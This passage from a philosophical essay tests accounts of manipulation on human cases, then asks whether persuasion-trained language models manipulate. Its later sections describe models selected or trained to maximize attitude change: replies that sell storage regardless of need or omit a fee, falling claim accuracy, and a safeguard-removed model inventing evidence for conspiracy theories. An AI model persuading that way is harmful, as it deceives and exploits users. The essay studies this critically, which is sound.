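On the belief version, neither Grace nor Victor counts as a manipulator. Grace would have said nothing if she had thought the syrup was safe, and Victor would have suggested something else if he had thought the diet was useless. But Neil wouldn't count as a manipulator either, because his conscience would have stopped him if he had thought Wendy didn't need the policy. He pitches to nearly everyone, just as Bruno does, so his recommendation gives Wendy no more evidence that she needs the policy than Bruno's would. It would be odd if Neil avoided being a manipulator by first deceiving himself.

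Some self-deceived sellers are easier to classify. Suppose Neil would have kept selling the policy even if he had stopped believing in it. He would then differ from Bruno only in having a comforting belief, and the belief version would count him as a manipulator. The difficult case is the seller who deceived himself because he was too honest to deceive anyone else.

The belief version is also strange when we apply it to Victor. We have to imagine that he has stopped believing in the diet, when the most important fact about him is that he wouldn't stop. He seems to get credit for how he would treat Hugh in a situation that is very unlikely to arise.

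The explanatory version did better than the others on earlier cases, but as it stands, it faces the same dilemma. If the target's reasons don't support the outcome, the fact that they support it can't be part of why the influencer acted, so this version counts everyone who gives mistaken advice as a manipulator, including Grace. If we require instead that the influencer's *view* of the target's reasons be part of the explanation, Grace and Victor don't count as manipulators, but neither does Neil, who recommended the policy to Wendy because he thought she needed it.

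But we can also ask why each of them held the view. Grace thought the syrup was contaminated because her colleague told her so, which is thin evidence, but still evidence about the syrup. Neil thinks Wendy needs the policy because he wants the commission, which has nothing to do with Wendy. Neil's pitch therefore has the same source as Bruno's, though Neil's desire for the commission works through a belief he sincerely holds.

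Victor is somewhere in between. Suppose his own joints improved in the month he started the diet, and this convinced him. He has since read about several trials in which the diet did nothing, but he is as convinced as ever. Something he learned about arthritis explains why he began to believe in the diet, but not why he still does.

| Does this person manipulate? | Fact version | Belief version | Explanatory version, going by the influencer's view | Explanatory version, going by why the influencer holds that view |
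|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace, who passes on a rumour | Yes | No | No | No |
| Victor, whom no evidence would move | Yes | No | No | Unclear |
| Neil, who talked himself into his pitch | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Petra, if she wants her friends to believe the story | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### The bullshitter and the believer

The condition in Petra's row matters because it isn't obvious what she is trying to achieve. If she wants her friends to believe the story about the hospital, she is a manipulator on every version. She would have shared it even if she had thought it was false, and her decision wasn't based on any reason for believing it. But she mainly wants her friends to believe that she is one of them, and they have good reason to believe that. It is true, and sharing the article is decent evidence of it, since people outside the group rarely do.

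Klenk holds that people like Petra choose what to share to communicate that they belong, not to reveal reasons. But if someone does belong, communicating it seems to give people a reason to think so. On his definition, then, Petra may not be manipulating her friends into accepting her. She also isn't manipulating them into believing the story, unless she was trying to make them believe it. She may just be spreading a false story without caring whether it is true.

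In *On Bullshit* (1986), Harry Frankfurt distinguished liars, who pay attention to the truth so that they can lead people away from it, from bullshitters, who pay no attention to it. One of his examples is a Fourth of July orator who goes on about the Founding Fathers and divine guidance. The orator wants people to think of him as a patriot. He isn't trying to deceive anyone about American history, but he doesn't care whether what he says is true. Petra is doing much the same thing online.

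Grace is careless, but she is not a bullshitter. She told Hugh about the syrup because she thought it was contaminated, and if she learned the next morning that it wasn't, she would call him, embarrassed. In the same position, Petra would probably leave her post up. A careless believer like Grace cares about the truth but doesn't take enough trouble over it, whereas a bullshitter may work hard on everything except the truth. Frankfurt pointed out that people in advertising and public relations often put great effort into their bullshit, and Klenk stopped calling manipulators careless for a similar reason.

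English law makes roughly the same distinction. In *Derry v Peek* (1889), the directors of a tramway company had told investors that it was entitled to use steam power, when it still needed the Board of Trade's consent. The House of Lords held that this wasn't fraud, because the directors honestly believed what they said, even if their grounds were poor. But Lord Herschell added that people commit fraud if they make a false statement recklessly, without caring whether it is true.

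Bruno doesn't care whether Tom does what he has reason to do, much as a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true. Frankfurt allowed that bullshit can happen to be true, much as Bruno's pitch happened to suit Tom. But someone can be indifferent to a person's reasons without being indifferent to the truth. The man in Trust Me, who gave two months of sound advice to prepare for one enormous lie, had to be careful about his facts. Neil believes what he tells Wendy, so he isn't bullshitting her, though he may have bullshitted himself in his first few months in the job.

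### Guilt that the father thinks is deserved

In the version of the case that Barnhill published in 2014, Mike is another sincere influencer, because he thinks his daughter Janice deserves the guilt he makes her feel about her trip to New York. *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, Barnhill's earlier workshop draft, describes Mike differently. Janice has booked a trip to Brazil, and Mike's real objection is that she should save her money. But he talks about how dangerous the country is, and he makes her feel guiltier than even he thinks she should. In a companion case, Janice has embezzled money from her employer. Over a weekend, Mike tells her repeatedly that what she did was wrong and that she should return the money. She feels very guilty and gives it back.

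Barnhill thought that Mike manipulates Janice about Brazil but not about the embezzlement. Her explanation was that Mike considers the guilt excessive in the first case and appropriate in the second. The New York case is a problem for this explanation, because Mike considers the guilt appropriate there too, yet Barnhill and Klenk both treat the case as manipulation.

If we take Janice's guilt as the outcome, the belief version agrees with the draft. Mike makes her feel guilty about Brazil though he thinks she has no good reason to, and he presumably wouldn't have made her feel guilty about the embezzlement if he had thought the same there. But in the New York case, the belief version implies that he isn't manipulating her, as long as he would have stopped if he had thought the guilt undeserved. On the fact version, it matters whether Janice really should feel guilty. If she shouldn't, because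 New York is about as safe as her own city, then Mike manipulates her whatever he thinks.

People who complain about guilt trips mostly seem to have something like the fact version in mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that making someone feel guilty about a plan may not be manipulation if the plan is seriously immoral, a condition that concerns the plan itself rather than anyone's opinion of it. One of Barnhill's examples in the draft also fits the fact version, although she used it to support a definition based on the manipulator's standards. Viewers who call a sad film manipulative think it makes them sadder than the events deserve, while viewers who disagree think the sadness is about right. They are arguing about how sad the film ought to make people, and the director's opinion wouldn't settle that.

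Mike hasn't checked whether his fear is reasonable, though he could look up New York's crime figures in five minutes. This may be better evidence of manipulation than his repetition, which isn't enough because he repeats himself just as much about the embezzlement. He doesn't want Janice to go, and as long as he doesn't check, he can go on thinking that she deserves to feel guilty. If that is why he doesn't check, he is more like Neil than Grace. If it hasn't occurred to him to check, he is an anxious father with out-of-date ideas about New York, and it is much less clear that he manipulates anyone.

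### Manipulating without a plan

Neil would be indignant if Wendy accused him of manipulating her, and Mike might be too, but that isn't much evidence in their favour. In *On Leaving Well Enough Alone*, a workshop paper, the philosopher Kate Manne observed that people accused of being manipulative tend to swear that they aren't that sort of person, and are often deceiving themselves. She held that manipulative behaviour has to be intentional, but that people can act intentionally without fully deliberating or understanding their own motives. In 2014 she published a chapter on this kind of manipulation, which she called "non-Machiavellian".

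Suppose Ruth's adult son is thinking of taking a job abroad. Whenever he brings it up, she finds herself talking about her headaches and how quiet the house has become. The headaches are real, and she would be hurt if anyone suggested they were connected to the job. But she never mentions them when he talks about his weekend, and she cheers up when he says he hasn't decided. Most people who knew the family would say that Ruth was manipulating her son without realising it.

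Tracking accounts can handle this case easily because none of the tests requires a conscious plan. Ruth would have talked about her headaches however good the job was for him, and quite possibly even if she had agreed that it was good. Klenk goes further and allows for manipulation without a hidden motive. Someone who posts the cruder of two pictures because crude pictures get attention may wish nobody any harm. A web designer may follow bad design principles for hooking visitors without meaning to mislead them. Klenk thinks that both can be manipulating people, because neither chose their method in order to show people their reasons.

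Ruth doesn't realise that she is trying to keep her son at home, whereas Neil knows that he is trying to sell Wendy a policy but doesn't realise why he thinks she needs it. Someone could therefore agree with Manne that people can manipulate without a conscious plan and still deny that Neil manipulates Wendy.

Marcia Baron gives one reason to count him as a manipulator. In a 2014 chapter on the mental state that manipulation requires, she argued that it can be enough to intend to get someone to do what you want and to be reckless about how you do it. In an earlier article, which Werner quotes, she emphasised arrogance instead. On that view, manipulative people suppose that other people's decisions are theirs to make and, if they mean well, also presume to know what the others need. That describes Victor fairly well but hardly describes Grace, who just didn't stop to check.

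But recklessness in Baron's sense concerns how people pursue an aim, and Neil may pursue his impeccably. He might explain every clause he thinks matters, hand Wendy a leaflet and tell her to take two weeks to think it over. He was reckless in forming his own opinion, long before he met her.

### Going by the influencer's own standards

Noggle's 1996 paper *Manipulative Actions* is a clear source of the idea that sincere people don't manipulate. It defends an early trickery account, on which influence that meets your own standards isn't manipulative, even if those standards are mistaken and you are to blame for the mistake. One of its examples is a racist who tries to make people share his racial fears because he thinks they ought to have them.

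In Werner's version of the example, a racist school principal talks down to a student from a group he considers inferior. He thinks that ideally she would be afraid and obey without thinking, so he chooses a tone that will stop her from thinking clearly. On Noggle's early view he isn't manipulating her, because by his own standards he is improving her. Yet Jason Hanna counts using one's tone to keep someone from thinking as a standard case of manipulation. Werner also imagines Egon, who is convinced that the ideal state for everyone else is whatever suits Egon. Egon deceives people and plays on their feelings whenever it helps him, but on Noggle's early view he never manipulates anyone, because he never leads them away from what he thinks is ideal for them.

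Most people's ideas about what is good for others lean towards what is good for themselves, and Egon is an extreme case. On Noggle's early view, the more someone's ideas lean that way, the less often their selfish behaviour counts as manipulation. Werner reasonably thinks it should count more often. The view also wrongly counts some respectful behaviour as manipulation. If the principal one day helps the student from professional habit and treats her with respect, the view makes him a manipulator, because he is moving her away from what he thinks she should be.

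Egon is less of a problem for tracking accounts. Noggle's early view compares what Egon does with what he thinks is ideal for people, and the two always match. The belief version depends instead on what he would have done if he had thought that their reasons were against it. Since he values nothing except getting what he wants, he would presumably have done the same, so he counts as a manipulator. The belief version can also distinguish between two principals who look alike. If they came to think that the student had no reason to fear them, one would be appalled at what he had done, and the other would go on frightening her because he likes the power. Werner suggests that beliefs like the principal's may not be about the student's good, and considering how he would react to such a change of mind is one way to find out.

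But on the belief version, the principal who would be appalled still isn't a manipulator, so Werner's original complaint stands. Werner's point about the day when the principal is helpful also applies in full. The principal thinks the student has no good reason to become better educated but helps her learn anyway, so on the belief version he manipulates her. The explanatory version can do better if we ignore his opinions and look at what moved him. If he answered her because she had asked a sensible question, he was responding to a real reason of hers.

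Klenk's view avoids some of this, because the principal didn't choose his tone to help the student see her reasons. Werner says views like Klenk's are more transparent, since they include norms that apply directly to how people treat each other. But in one of Werner's variations, the principal thinks his arrogance expresses his group's superiority and is therefore a good reason for the student to fear him. He might then choose the tone to show her that reason. If Klenk counts this as trying to reveal reasons, then on his view the principal isn't manipulating her. If Klenk doesn't count it, because there is no such reason, then an honest teacher who explains a mistaken theory isn't trying to reveal reasons either.

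Werner also argues that Noggle's early view is little help to people who want to avoid manipulating others. Noggle had rejected the target's standards because influencers often don't know them. Manne replied that Noggle's proposal has a matching drawback, since other people often don't know the influencer's standards. Noggle accepted that outsiders would find manipulation hard to detect and hoped that people would examine their own intentions. He later proposed judging individuals by their own standards but using objective standards for public policy, such as whether doctors should nudge patients. Werner objects that nothing would then connect the two uses of the word "manipulation".

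Werner thinks people won't learn enough by examining their own intentions. They have to go by both their own ideals and what is ideal for the other person. If you imagine yourself in her place with your own tastes and commitments, you ignore how she differs from you. But if you also imagine having all of her values, you no longer go by your own ideals. To strike the right balance, you would need to know what is really good for her, which isn't supposed to matter on Noggle's early view.

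Tracking accounts offer somewhat better guidance. You can ask yourself whether you would drop your advice if you learned it didn't suit the person. Bruno, if he were honest, would answer no. But Grace would truthfully answer yes and then tell Hugh to throw away his syrup. Neil would answer yes too. Both needed to ask how they knew their advice was suitable, but the belief version doesn't require that.

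### Is carelessness a different fault?

The simplest reply is that Grace did something wrong but it wasn't manipulation. She should have checked, so her fault was epistemic, meaning that it lay in how she formed her belief. Hugh's likely reaction supports this reply. When he finds out about the rumour, he will tell her that she should have looked it up, whereas a customer who finds out about Bruno will feel used. The reply also fits the effect of higher stakes. If Grace had told Hugh to throw away his heart tablets, failing to check would have been far worse, but no more manipulative.

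The same can be said for Victor. He is dogmatic, and Hugh would be unwise to take medical advice from him, but that is a fault in Victor's thinking. The reply is less convincing in Neil's case. Wendy can complain that Neil should have checked, but she also has the same complaint as Bruno's customers, that his wish for money decided what he told her, and he didn't treat her any better by first arranging not to notice.

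Another reply adds the condition that sincere belief counts in an influencer's favour only if she formed it with reasonable care. Werner mentions the idea that influencers are responsible for overcoming their own bias, and that failing to try is part of what makes people manipulative. With this condition Neil is a manipulator, but so is Grace, and manipulation starts to look like ordinary negligence. It is also hard to say how much care is enough. According to Werner, someone who really cared about another person's good would notice how her situation and interests differ from his own, allow for disagreement about ideals, know his own limits, be willing to discuss her reasons with her, and respect commitments that she can't justify by argument. Those are good habits, but almost everyone lapses from them in everyday life, even with family.

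A narrower condition would work better. Neil's belief doesn't excuse him, because he formed it and keeps it to make it easier to get what he wants from people like Wendy. Grace gained nothing by believing the rumour. We could therefore say that an influencer's view of the target's reasons counts in her favour unless she holds it because of what she stands to gain from the influence. Mike would then be a manipulator if he avoids the crime figures so that he can keep objecting to the trip. Victor would be one if he turned out to be selling the vegetables and stayed so sure for that reason.

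We could test Neil by changing what he gains. Suppose his firm stops paying commission on this policy and starts paying it on another. If he believes within a month that everybody needs the new policy and that the old one was never much good, his opinions depended on his commission. But most people's opinions about their own work depend a little on what they gain from it. A physiotherapist who thinks physiotherapy helps bad backs has read some of the research and also makes her living from treating them. It would be absurd to call her a manipulator every time she recommends treatment.

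This is a good reason to let manipulation come in degrees. Manne thinks manipulativeness does, and that most people are a bit manipulative from time to time. The physiotherapist would then be slightly manipulative at most, and Neil much more so. In his 2022 article, Klenk allows degrees only in how wrong manipulation is, so he would have to draw a line somewhere between the two.

If manipulation comes in degrees, we would still have to say what varies. It can't be how closely someone's advice follows what people need, although that is easiest to measure. When Esther's manager bribed her each time a customer didn't need the policy, her pitches became as unreliable as Bruno's, but she was still less of a manipulator than he was.

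The degree should instead depend on how far the influencer's interest in the outcome explains the opinion she acts on. Nobody can measure that precisely, least of all in themselves. But Wendy could ask Neil what sort of customer he would advise not to buy the policy. If he can't think of one, his interest in the outcome may be shaping his advice. If he says the policy would be pointless for someone who already had similar cover, he may notice that Wendy already has it.

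## Can a language model without intentions fail to track reasons?

Wendy could ask a chatbot that sells insurance what sort of customer shouldn't buy the policy, just as she could ask Neil. It would probably give a sensible answer, but it may have no motives to reconsider in light of that answer. A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Theories of manipulation mostly describe influencers who aim at things, care about them or disregard them, and philosophers dispute whether a language model does any of this.

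The dispute affects some versions of the test more than others. The belief version depends on what the influencer would have done if she had believed something else, so it doesn't clearly apply to a model without beliefs. The fact and explanatory versions depend only on what the influencer would have done and why, and a model does produce some replies rather than others, with some explanation for which ones it produces.

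Recent work is mostly sceptical about intentions in models. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) finds no strong evidence that models have the agency or intentionality people attribute to them. "Intentionality" here means being about something, as beliefs and desires are. The philosopher Grindrod argues that a model's words have this property because the model produces them by exploiting a mapping between its internal states and the world. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* points out that even if he is right, the model might not be using the mapping intentionally. *The Ghost in the Grammar* (Costa, 2026) criticizes AI safety researchers for projecting "intention" onto these systems without examining the concept.

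Others describe a model as playing a character, which lets them say that the character wants a sale without saying that the model wants anything. Berger and Dung (2026), in *Mask or Mind?*, object that it is unclear what such views predict, or how an experiment could distinguish them from the view that models have mental states. Nobody is likely to settle this dispute soon, so a way to identify manipulation without settling it would be useful.

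### Influence that is no accident

Klenk argues in *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* (Cardiff University, 2024) that manipulative influence must be non-accidental but need not be intended, because a function can make influence non-accidental. YouTube's recommender system, for example, suggests the videos it does because it optimizes for watch time. That explanation is literally true, although saying that the system "wants" people to stay is a metaphor. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) applies the indifference view to such systems by asking whether the function of their influence is to reveal reasons.

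The stuck thermometer shows why the function matters. It fails to track the temperature, but it doesn't manipulate anyone, because people's reactions had nothing to do with its getting stuck. Now suppose a landlord's purchasing software orders whichever thermometers lead to the fewest tenant complaints, and ends up ordering a brand that sticks at 20 degrees. Nobody planned this, but the thermometers are on the wall because of what they lead tenants to believe, which looks much more like manipulation.

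Jessica Pepp, Rachel Sterken, Matthew McKeever and Eliot Michaelson defend a similar idea in "Manipulative Machines", a chapter of Jongepier and Klenk's *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* (2022). They imagine Jane, who is superstitious about stepping on cracks and mistakes a thin streak of mud for one. The mud gives her a false belief and a pointless fear, but it doesn't manipulate her, because its effect on people doesn't help explain why it looks like a crack. By contrast, an advert appears in a person's Facebook feed partly because of its likely effect on that person.

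Biologists have long needed to describe deception that involves no intentions. A harmless fly with a wasp's stripes misleads birds, and it has stripes because birds avoided its striped ancestors. *AI Deception* (2025) bases its definition of deception by AI systems on this kind of animal signalling. Training a model is also a form of selection, so it can give the model's replies a function in much the same way.

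Klenk's view differs from that of Pepp and colleagues on whether a model can manipulate people with good arguments. Pepp and colleagues add their condition to accounts on which manipulation makes people fall short of ideals for belief, desire or emotion, or interferes with their rational decision-making. A model that convinces people of something true with sound arguments does neither, so it doesn't manipulate them on these accounts. On Klenk's view, it still does if it uses the arguments only because they work.

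Klenk admits that his view risks classifying all generative AI as manipulative. I don't think it has to, because he also requires the influence to have a goal.

A model trained only to predict text from the internet does not have the goal of affecting its readers, since their reactions played no part in its training. It can still affect them, but only as a yawn can make other people yawn. Chatbots are different, because companies also train them on people's ratings. In the procedure that Klenk describes, people rank a model's replies, a second model learns to predict the rankings, and further training favours replies that the second model scores highly. A high rating is an effect on a person, so this training favours replies for their predicted effect on people. But raters often prefer a reply because it gives them good reasons, so a chatbot can produce a reply partly because it reveals reasons.

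### Do only people manipulate?

In another chapter of *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*, Massimiliano Cappuccio, Constantine Sandis and Austin Wyatt argue that holding technology responsible for manipulation is misleading and makes technology a scapegoat. They think we should look for the human agency behind the manipulation. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests that lawyers might do so by imputing an intention to an AI system based on what its designers or users intended, what the product is for, or what effects people could have foreseen.

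In a post for Cardiff University, Pepp and her co-authors use an example to challenge the view that only people can manipulate. An engineer at Instagram builds an algorithm to suggest videos that will interest users, and measures interest by how long they watch. The algorithm ends up showing far-right propaganda and gun adverts to people of all political views, because even those who hate the videos keep watching. The engineer did not foresee this, so if only people can manipulate, it seems that nobody manipulated these viewers.

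A defender of the people-only view can reply that the engineer's ignorance won't last. Once the company sees the results and leaves the algorithm running, it is knowingly using propaganda to hold people's attention. The indifference view strengthens this reply, because on that view manipulation doesn't require an intention to mislead. Klenk describes web page owners who let software test several versions of a page and automatically adopt the one that sells most. If that version tricks customers, the owners may count as manipulators simply because they didn't care how it worked.

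That leaves only the period when the people in charge sincerely think the system is serving its users. It would be odd if the videos began to manipulate viewers on the day the engineer read a report about them. Klenk makes a related point by imagining Iago as a cyborg. Whatever was wrong with how Othello came to believe Desdemona was unfaithful would still be wrong.

*Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) distinguishes thin standards, which apply to anything whose output we can evaluate, from stronger ones that involve accountability and justification. A model can fail the thin standard of tracking reasons without being to blame, while the company that released it has to answer for the failure. Pepp and her co-authors also want companies to take precautions before releasing such systems, so their disagreement with Cappuccio, Sandis and Wyatt is partly about whether to call a machine a "manipulator".

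Pepp and colleagues consider treating the word "manipulative" as loose talk when it is applied to machines, as when we say that a crime scene "suggests" a burglary. They prefer to argue that a concept of manipulation that covers machines would serve us better, whatever the word means now. One reason is that regulators could then look at how a system influences people and what sustains that influence, instead of making fallible judgments about somebody's state of mind. This is a good reason to regulate systems by their function, but regulators could do that without calling the systems manipulative.

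### Training a model to persuade

The question matters most for persuasion-optimized models, which developers train, select or prompt to maximize measured change in people's attitudes or behaviour. In early 2024, Klenk treated training for persuasion as a possible future use of generative AI, and researchers have since tried it. The basic procedure has three steps:

1. The model generates several candidate replies to the same person.
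2. The developer scores each reply by how far it moves people towards some conclusion. She can survey people before and after they read it, or use a second model that predicts the change.
3. She either sends the reply with the highest score, which is selection, or adjusts the model so that it produces high-scoring replies more often, which is reinforcement.

With reinforcement, she repeats these steps many times. The quantity she is trying to maximize is the expected change in attitude:

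J = E[after(x, y) − before(x)]

Here x is a person together with the conversation so far, and y is the model's reply. The term before(x) is how strongly the person agrees with the conclusion at the start, say from 0 to 100, and after(x, y) is how strongly they agree after reading the reply. E is the average over people and replies. The formula does not represent whether the person has good reason to accept the conclusion. A change of 20 points counts the same whether it brings someone closer to the truth or further from it.

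We can add such a term. Let g(x) be 1 if the person's reasons support the conclusion and 0 if they don't:

J′ = E[g(x) × (after(x, y) − before(x))]

This objective rewards only changes towards supported conclusions, but it is weaker than it looks. Suppose again that 60 of 100 customers have good reason to buy a policy, that a pitch moves any customer 20 points towards buying, and that saying nothing moves nobody.

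| What the training rewards | Average score for pitching to all 100 | Average score for pitching only to the 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Any change towards buying | 20 | 12 |
| Change only in customers with good reason to buy | 12 | 12 |
| Change in those customers, minus change in the others | 4 | 12 |

The first objective favours pitching to everyone. The second doesn't favour either policy, because pitching to the other 40 doesn't change the score. A model that has learned to pitch to the 60 may well carry on with the rest. The third is the only objective under which stopping raises the model's score, because it sets g(x) to −1 instead of 0 for customers without good reason to buy.

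Even the third objective covers only the aim. If a customer needs the policy, a fake deadline that moves them by 20 points scores as well as an explanation that does the same. To cover the method, the developer would have to score how the change came about. She could tell people afterwards what the reply left out or made up, and count only whatever change remains.

Somebody also has to supply the values of g. If the sales department supplies them, and its staff have convinced themselves that everybody needs the policy, the model will inherit Neil's problem. On disputed political questions, it is hard to think of anyone both sides would trust to supply them.

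### What the objective leaves open

A model trained on the first objective isn't necessarily manipulative. The objective ignores people's reasons, but those reasons can still affect the score by changing how people respond. Suppose that customers who don't need the policy tend to realise they don't need it, so that a pitch moves them only 2 points. Pitching to everyone still scores 12.8, slightly more than the 12 from pitching only to the 60 who need it. But if each pitch also annoys the customer and loses 5 points, pitching to everyone scores 7.8 and pitching only to the 60 scores 9, so training favours leaving the others alone.

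A language model trained to give replies that people score highly resembles a tax lawyer who gives good advice because bad advice would lose her clients. If sound arguments persuade people best, the model will use them, but only because they persuade. How well it tracks people's reasons therefore depends on how well people can judge those reasons themselves. Training favors any reply that scores highly, including one that succeeds because people judge badly. For example, if seven replies mention a cancellation fee and an eighth omits it, the eighth may well score highest.

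Selection can have this result even if all eight replies come from a model trained purely to inform people. The eighth reaches the customer because it sells, much as the fundraiser's photograph reached donors because it raised the most money in a trial. It would be a mistake to examine only the model and not the step that chooses among its replies.

A model's earlier training can also restore some tracking. If its developers have trained it not to say false things, it has fewer ways to argue for a conclusion that the evidence doesn't support, and a customer who asks whether she needs the policy may get a truthful answer. But James drove his cousin to suicide without lying to him, so honesty in this sense isn't enough. We would need experiments to find out whether this honesty survives further training for persuasion.

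The operator, meaning the company or person who deploys the model, can also restore tracking by choosing what the model is used to promote. A health agency might use a persuasion-optimized model only to recommend vaccines that the evidence supports, and withdraw it if the evidence changed. Like the cafeteria manager's aim, the agency's aim would then track people's reasons, even though the model's choice of words might not.

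### Selling a subscription

Suppose a company sells extra online storage for £3 a month. Maya, who runs its website, trains a general-purpose model to increase sales. Joel and Ines chat with it. Joel's free storage is full, and his phone stopped backing up his photos in March. Ines has used 4 of her 15 free gigabytes and hardly ever takes pictures.

During training, the model tried different replies on customers like them. The percentages who then subscribed, which are invented, were as follows:

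| Reply | Customers like Joel | Customers like Ines |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate summary of the customer's own storage | 30% | 1% |
| A true but general warning that people lose photos when phones break | 20% | 8% |

The trained model therefore tells Joel that his photos since March exist only on his phone and gives Ines the general warning, and both subscribe.

If Maya would have left the model running after learning that many subscribers never use the storage, she is manipulating customers like Ines through the model, whether or not the model has intentions. But if she sincerely believed that only people who needed more storage would pay for it, and she switches the model off when she sees the figures, she is more like Grace, who passed on a rumour without checking it.

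The training objective fails to track reasons, whatever Maya believed. It rewarded the warning to Ines because the warning led to sales, and it would have rewarded any other reply that sold equally well. The same is true of the summary Joel got, which showed him exactly why he should subscribe but whose function was to sell him a subscription.

The trained model is harder to assess because its replies do vary with the customer's needs. If Joel's storage had been nearly empty, the model wouldn't have sent him the summary. On a narrow reading of the fact version, it therefore didn't manipulate him. But that reading would also clear any persuader who tailors messages well enough. We should ask instead whether the model would still have tried to sell Joel the subscription, and it would have, using the warning.

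Klenk suggests comparing a system's actual output with what it would have produced if the aim had been to reveal reasons. This test would catch the warning to Ines but miss the summary for Joel, just as Klenk's similar proposal about people missed Bruno. Reading the transcripts more closely wouldn't help either, because, as Klenk points out, a sentence such as "you promised to give it to me!" can be part of a guilt trip or of an innocent conversation.

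A better test is to change only the customer's need, as the regulator could by sending two actors to a seller. Maya's colleagues could rerun Joel's conversation a thousand times with his storage nearly empty and count how often the model still recommends the subscription. Nobody could repeat the test that often with Bruno, because he would remember the earlier customers. We can therefore partly measure counterfactual claims about a model that would be hard to establish about a person, although the results show only how the model behaves, not why.

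In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, Tarsney argues that AI-generated content should meet stricter standards against manipulation than we ordinarily apply to people. On this view, the model could fall short even if a salesperson on commission would have treated Ines no better. Part of his concern is scale, since the model can talk to all of the customers at once, while a salesperson can frighten only so many in a day.

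Suppose Maya keeps the model but adds a rule that bars it from offering the subscription to anyone who has used less than 10 gigabytes. Ines doesn't know about the rule. Joel still gets his summary, but now partly because he needs storage, since the rule would otherwise have stopped the offer. Maya's system as a whole therefore doesn't manipulate Joel, at least on the loose reading that cleared Dennis, but the rule changes nothing if we assess the trained model alone.

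Assessing the whole system makes more sense, since it produced the message Joel read. But the rule covers only the cases Maya thought of. If Joel mentions that he is moving all his photos to another service next week, the rule still allows the offer, and the training still favours the reply most likely to make him subscribe.

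## What do experiments show about persuasion-trained language models?

Maya's colleagues could test directly whether the model's recommendation depends on Joel's need by rerunning his conversation with his storage nearly empty. Most research on persuasive models instead measures how much a conversation changes people's opinions. A model that changes opinions a lot may still be tracking people's reasons, so the size of the change alone is weak evidence of manipulation.

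We would learn more from results that showed whether a model urges people towards a conclusion only when their reasons support it (the aim), whether its claims stay accurate as it becomes more persuasive (the method), and whether people move as far towards unsupported conclusions as towards supported ones (the response). Several experiments bear on these questions, but the researchers weren't testing reasons-tracking accounts, so any conclusions about tracking are inferences.

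### More claims, less accuracy

The largest body of evidence about the method comes from Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, who ran three experiments with 76,977 UK adults and 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted with a model instructed to argue for one side, and rated the statement again. The researchers compared these participants with people who had no persuasive conversation, and used another model to check the accuracy of 466,769 claims.

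The researchers made models more persuasive partly by selecting among possible replies. They trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would move someone's opinion. At each turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, and the participant saw the one predicted to move their opinion the most. The researchers also trained some models to imitate the most persuasive of the earlier conversations, and compared two versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained differently.

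| What differed | Change in persuasive effect, in points | Change in share of accurate claims, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting the reply with the highest predicted effect (Llama models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Imitating persuasive conversations (Llama models) | +0.3, which could be chance | +4.9 |
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 one | +3.5 | −12.5 |

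Prompts also made a difference. Models told to supply facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points on average, while models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved them by 8.3. But when the newer GPT-4o was told to supply facts, only 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions.

Hackenburg and colleagues found some evidence that the models did not persuade people by misleading them. When they told a Llama model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The number of claims mattered, whether or not they were true. Each extra claim went with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion, and the conditions that produced the most claims also tended to produce the least accurate ones.

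This is roughly what we should expect from an indifferent influencer, though it may sound reassuring. If piling up claims works, Bruno will keep doing it even as he runs out of true ones. The step that selected replies gave weight to accuracy only insofar as it affected people's opinions. We can infer that its choice of method didn't track reasons, even though most of the claims it let through were true.

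The inference is limited because the 2.2-point fall is small and the accuracy of claims only roughly indicates whether a method reveals reasons, since true claims can be irrelevant and false ones can be honest mistakes, like Grace's about the cough syrup. The fact-checking model's accuracy scores correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers, but on only 198 messages, all from one version of GPT-4o.

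The models in these experiments persuaded people mainly with a large supply of apparent evidence, which could work on nearly anyone. Giving them details such as a participant's existing opinion, age and political party increased persuasion by only about 0.4 points. These results also cast some doubt on the idea that a persuasive model must work like James, who built his argument around what his cousin Jacques believed.

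### Arguing for conspiracy theories

The response is hard to study with political questions, since people disagree about which conclusions the evidence supports. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) used conspiracy theories, where this is usually clearer, in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. They asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned a model to argue for or against it. An automated fact-check rated 91 per cent of the theories in the first three studies as false.

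| Participants | Model and instructions | Change in belief when the model argued for the theory | Change in belief when it argued against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,092 | GPT-4o with its safeguards removed; could invent evidence | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| 814 | Standard GPT-4o; could invent evidence | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| 818 | Standard GPT-4o; had to use accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |

Belief is again on a scale from 0 to 100. In the first two studies, people moved about as far towards theories that were mostly false as away from them, and the difference could easily be due to chance. So on average their response didn't track the evidence.

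Averages hide some differences, however. In the first study, 16 per cent of people moved at least 40 points when the model argued against the theory, but only 7 per cent did when the model argued for it. In a fourth study, with 1,272 people and four newer models, participants also wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation. When the models argued against a theory, the share of people who said they would publish a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points. When the models argued for a theory, none raised that share by more than 9 points, and even the largest increases could have been due to chance. People were apparently more careful about what they would say in public than about what they believed, so whether their response tracked the evidence depended on which outcome the researchers measured.

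The people who came to believe the theories also may not have responded badly to their reasons. If a model that sounds like an expert tells you about a leaked memo, it may be sensible to become more confident in the theory, even though the memo doesn't exist. People who respond this way fail to track the objective reasons but may track the reasons they seem to have. Defenders of Noggle's Mistake Account can say that the models induced false beliefs. Theorists who locate manipulation in the influencer can say that the fault lay in inventing the memo.

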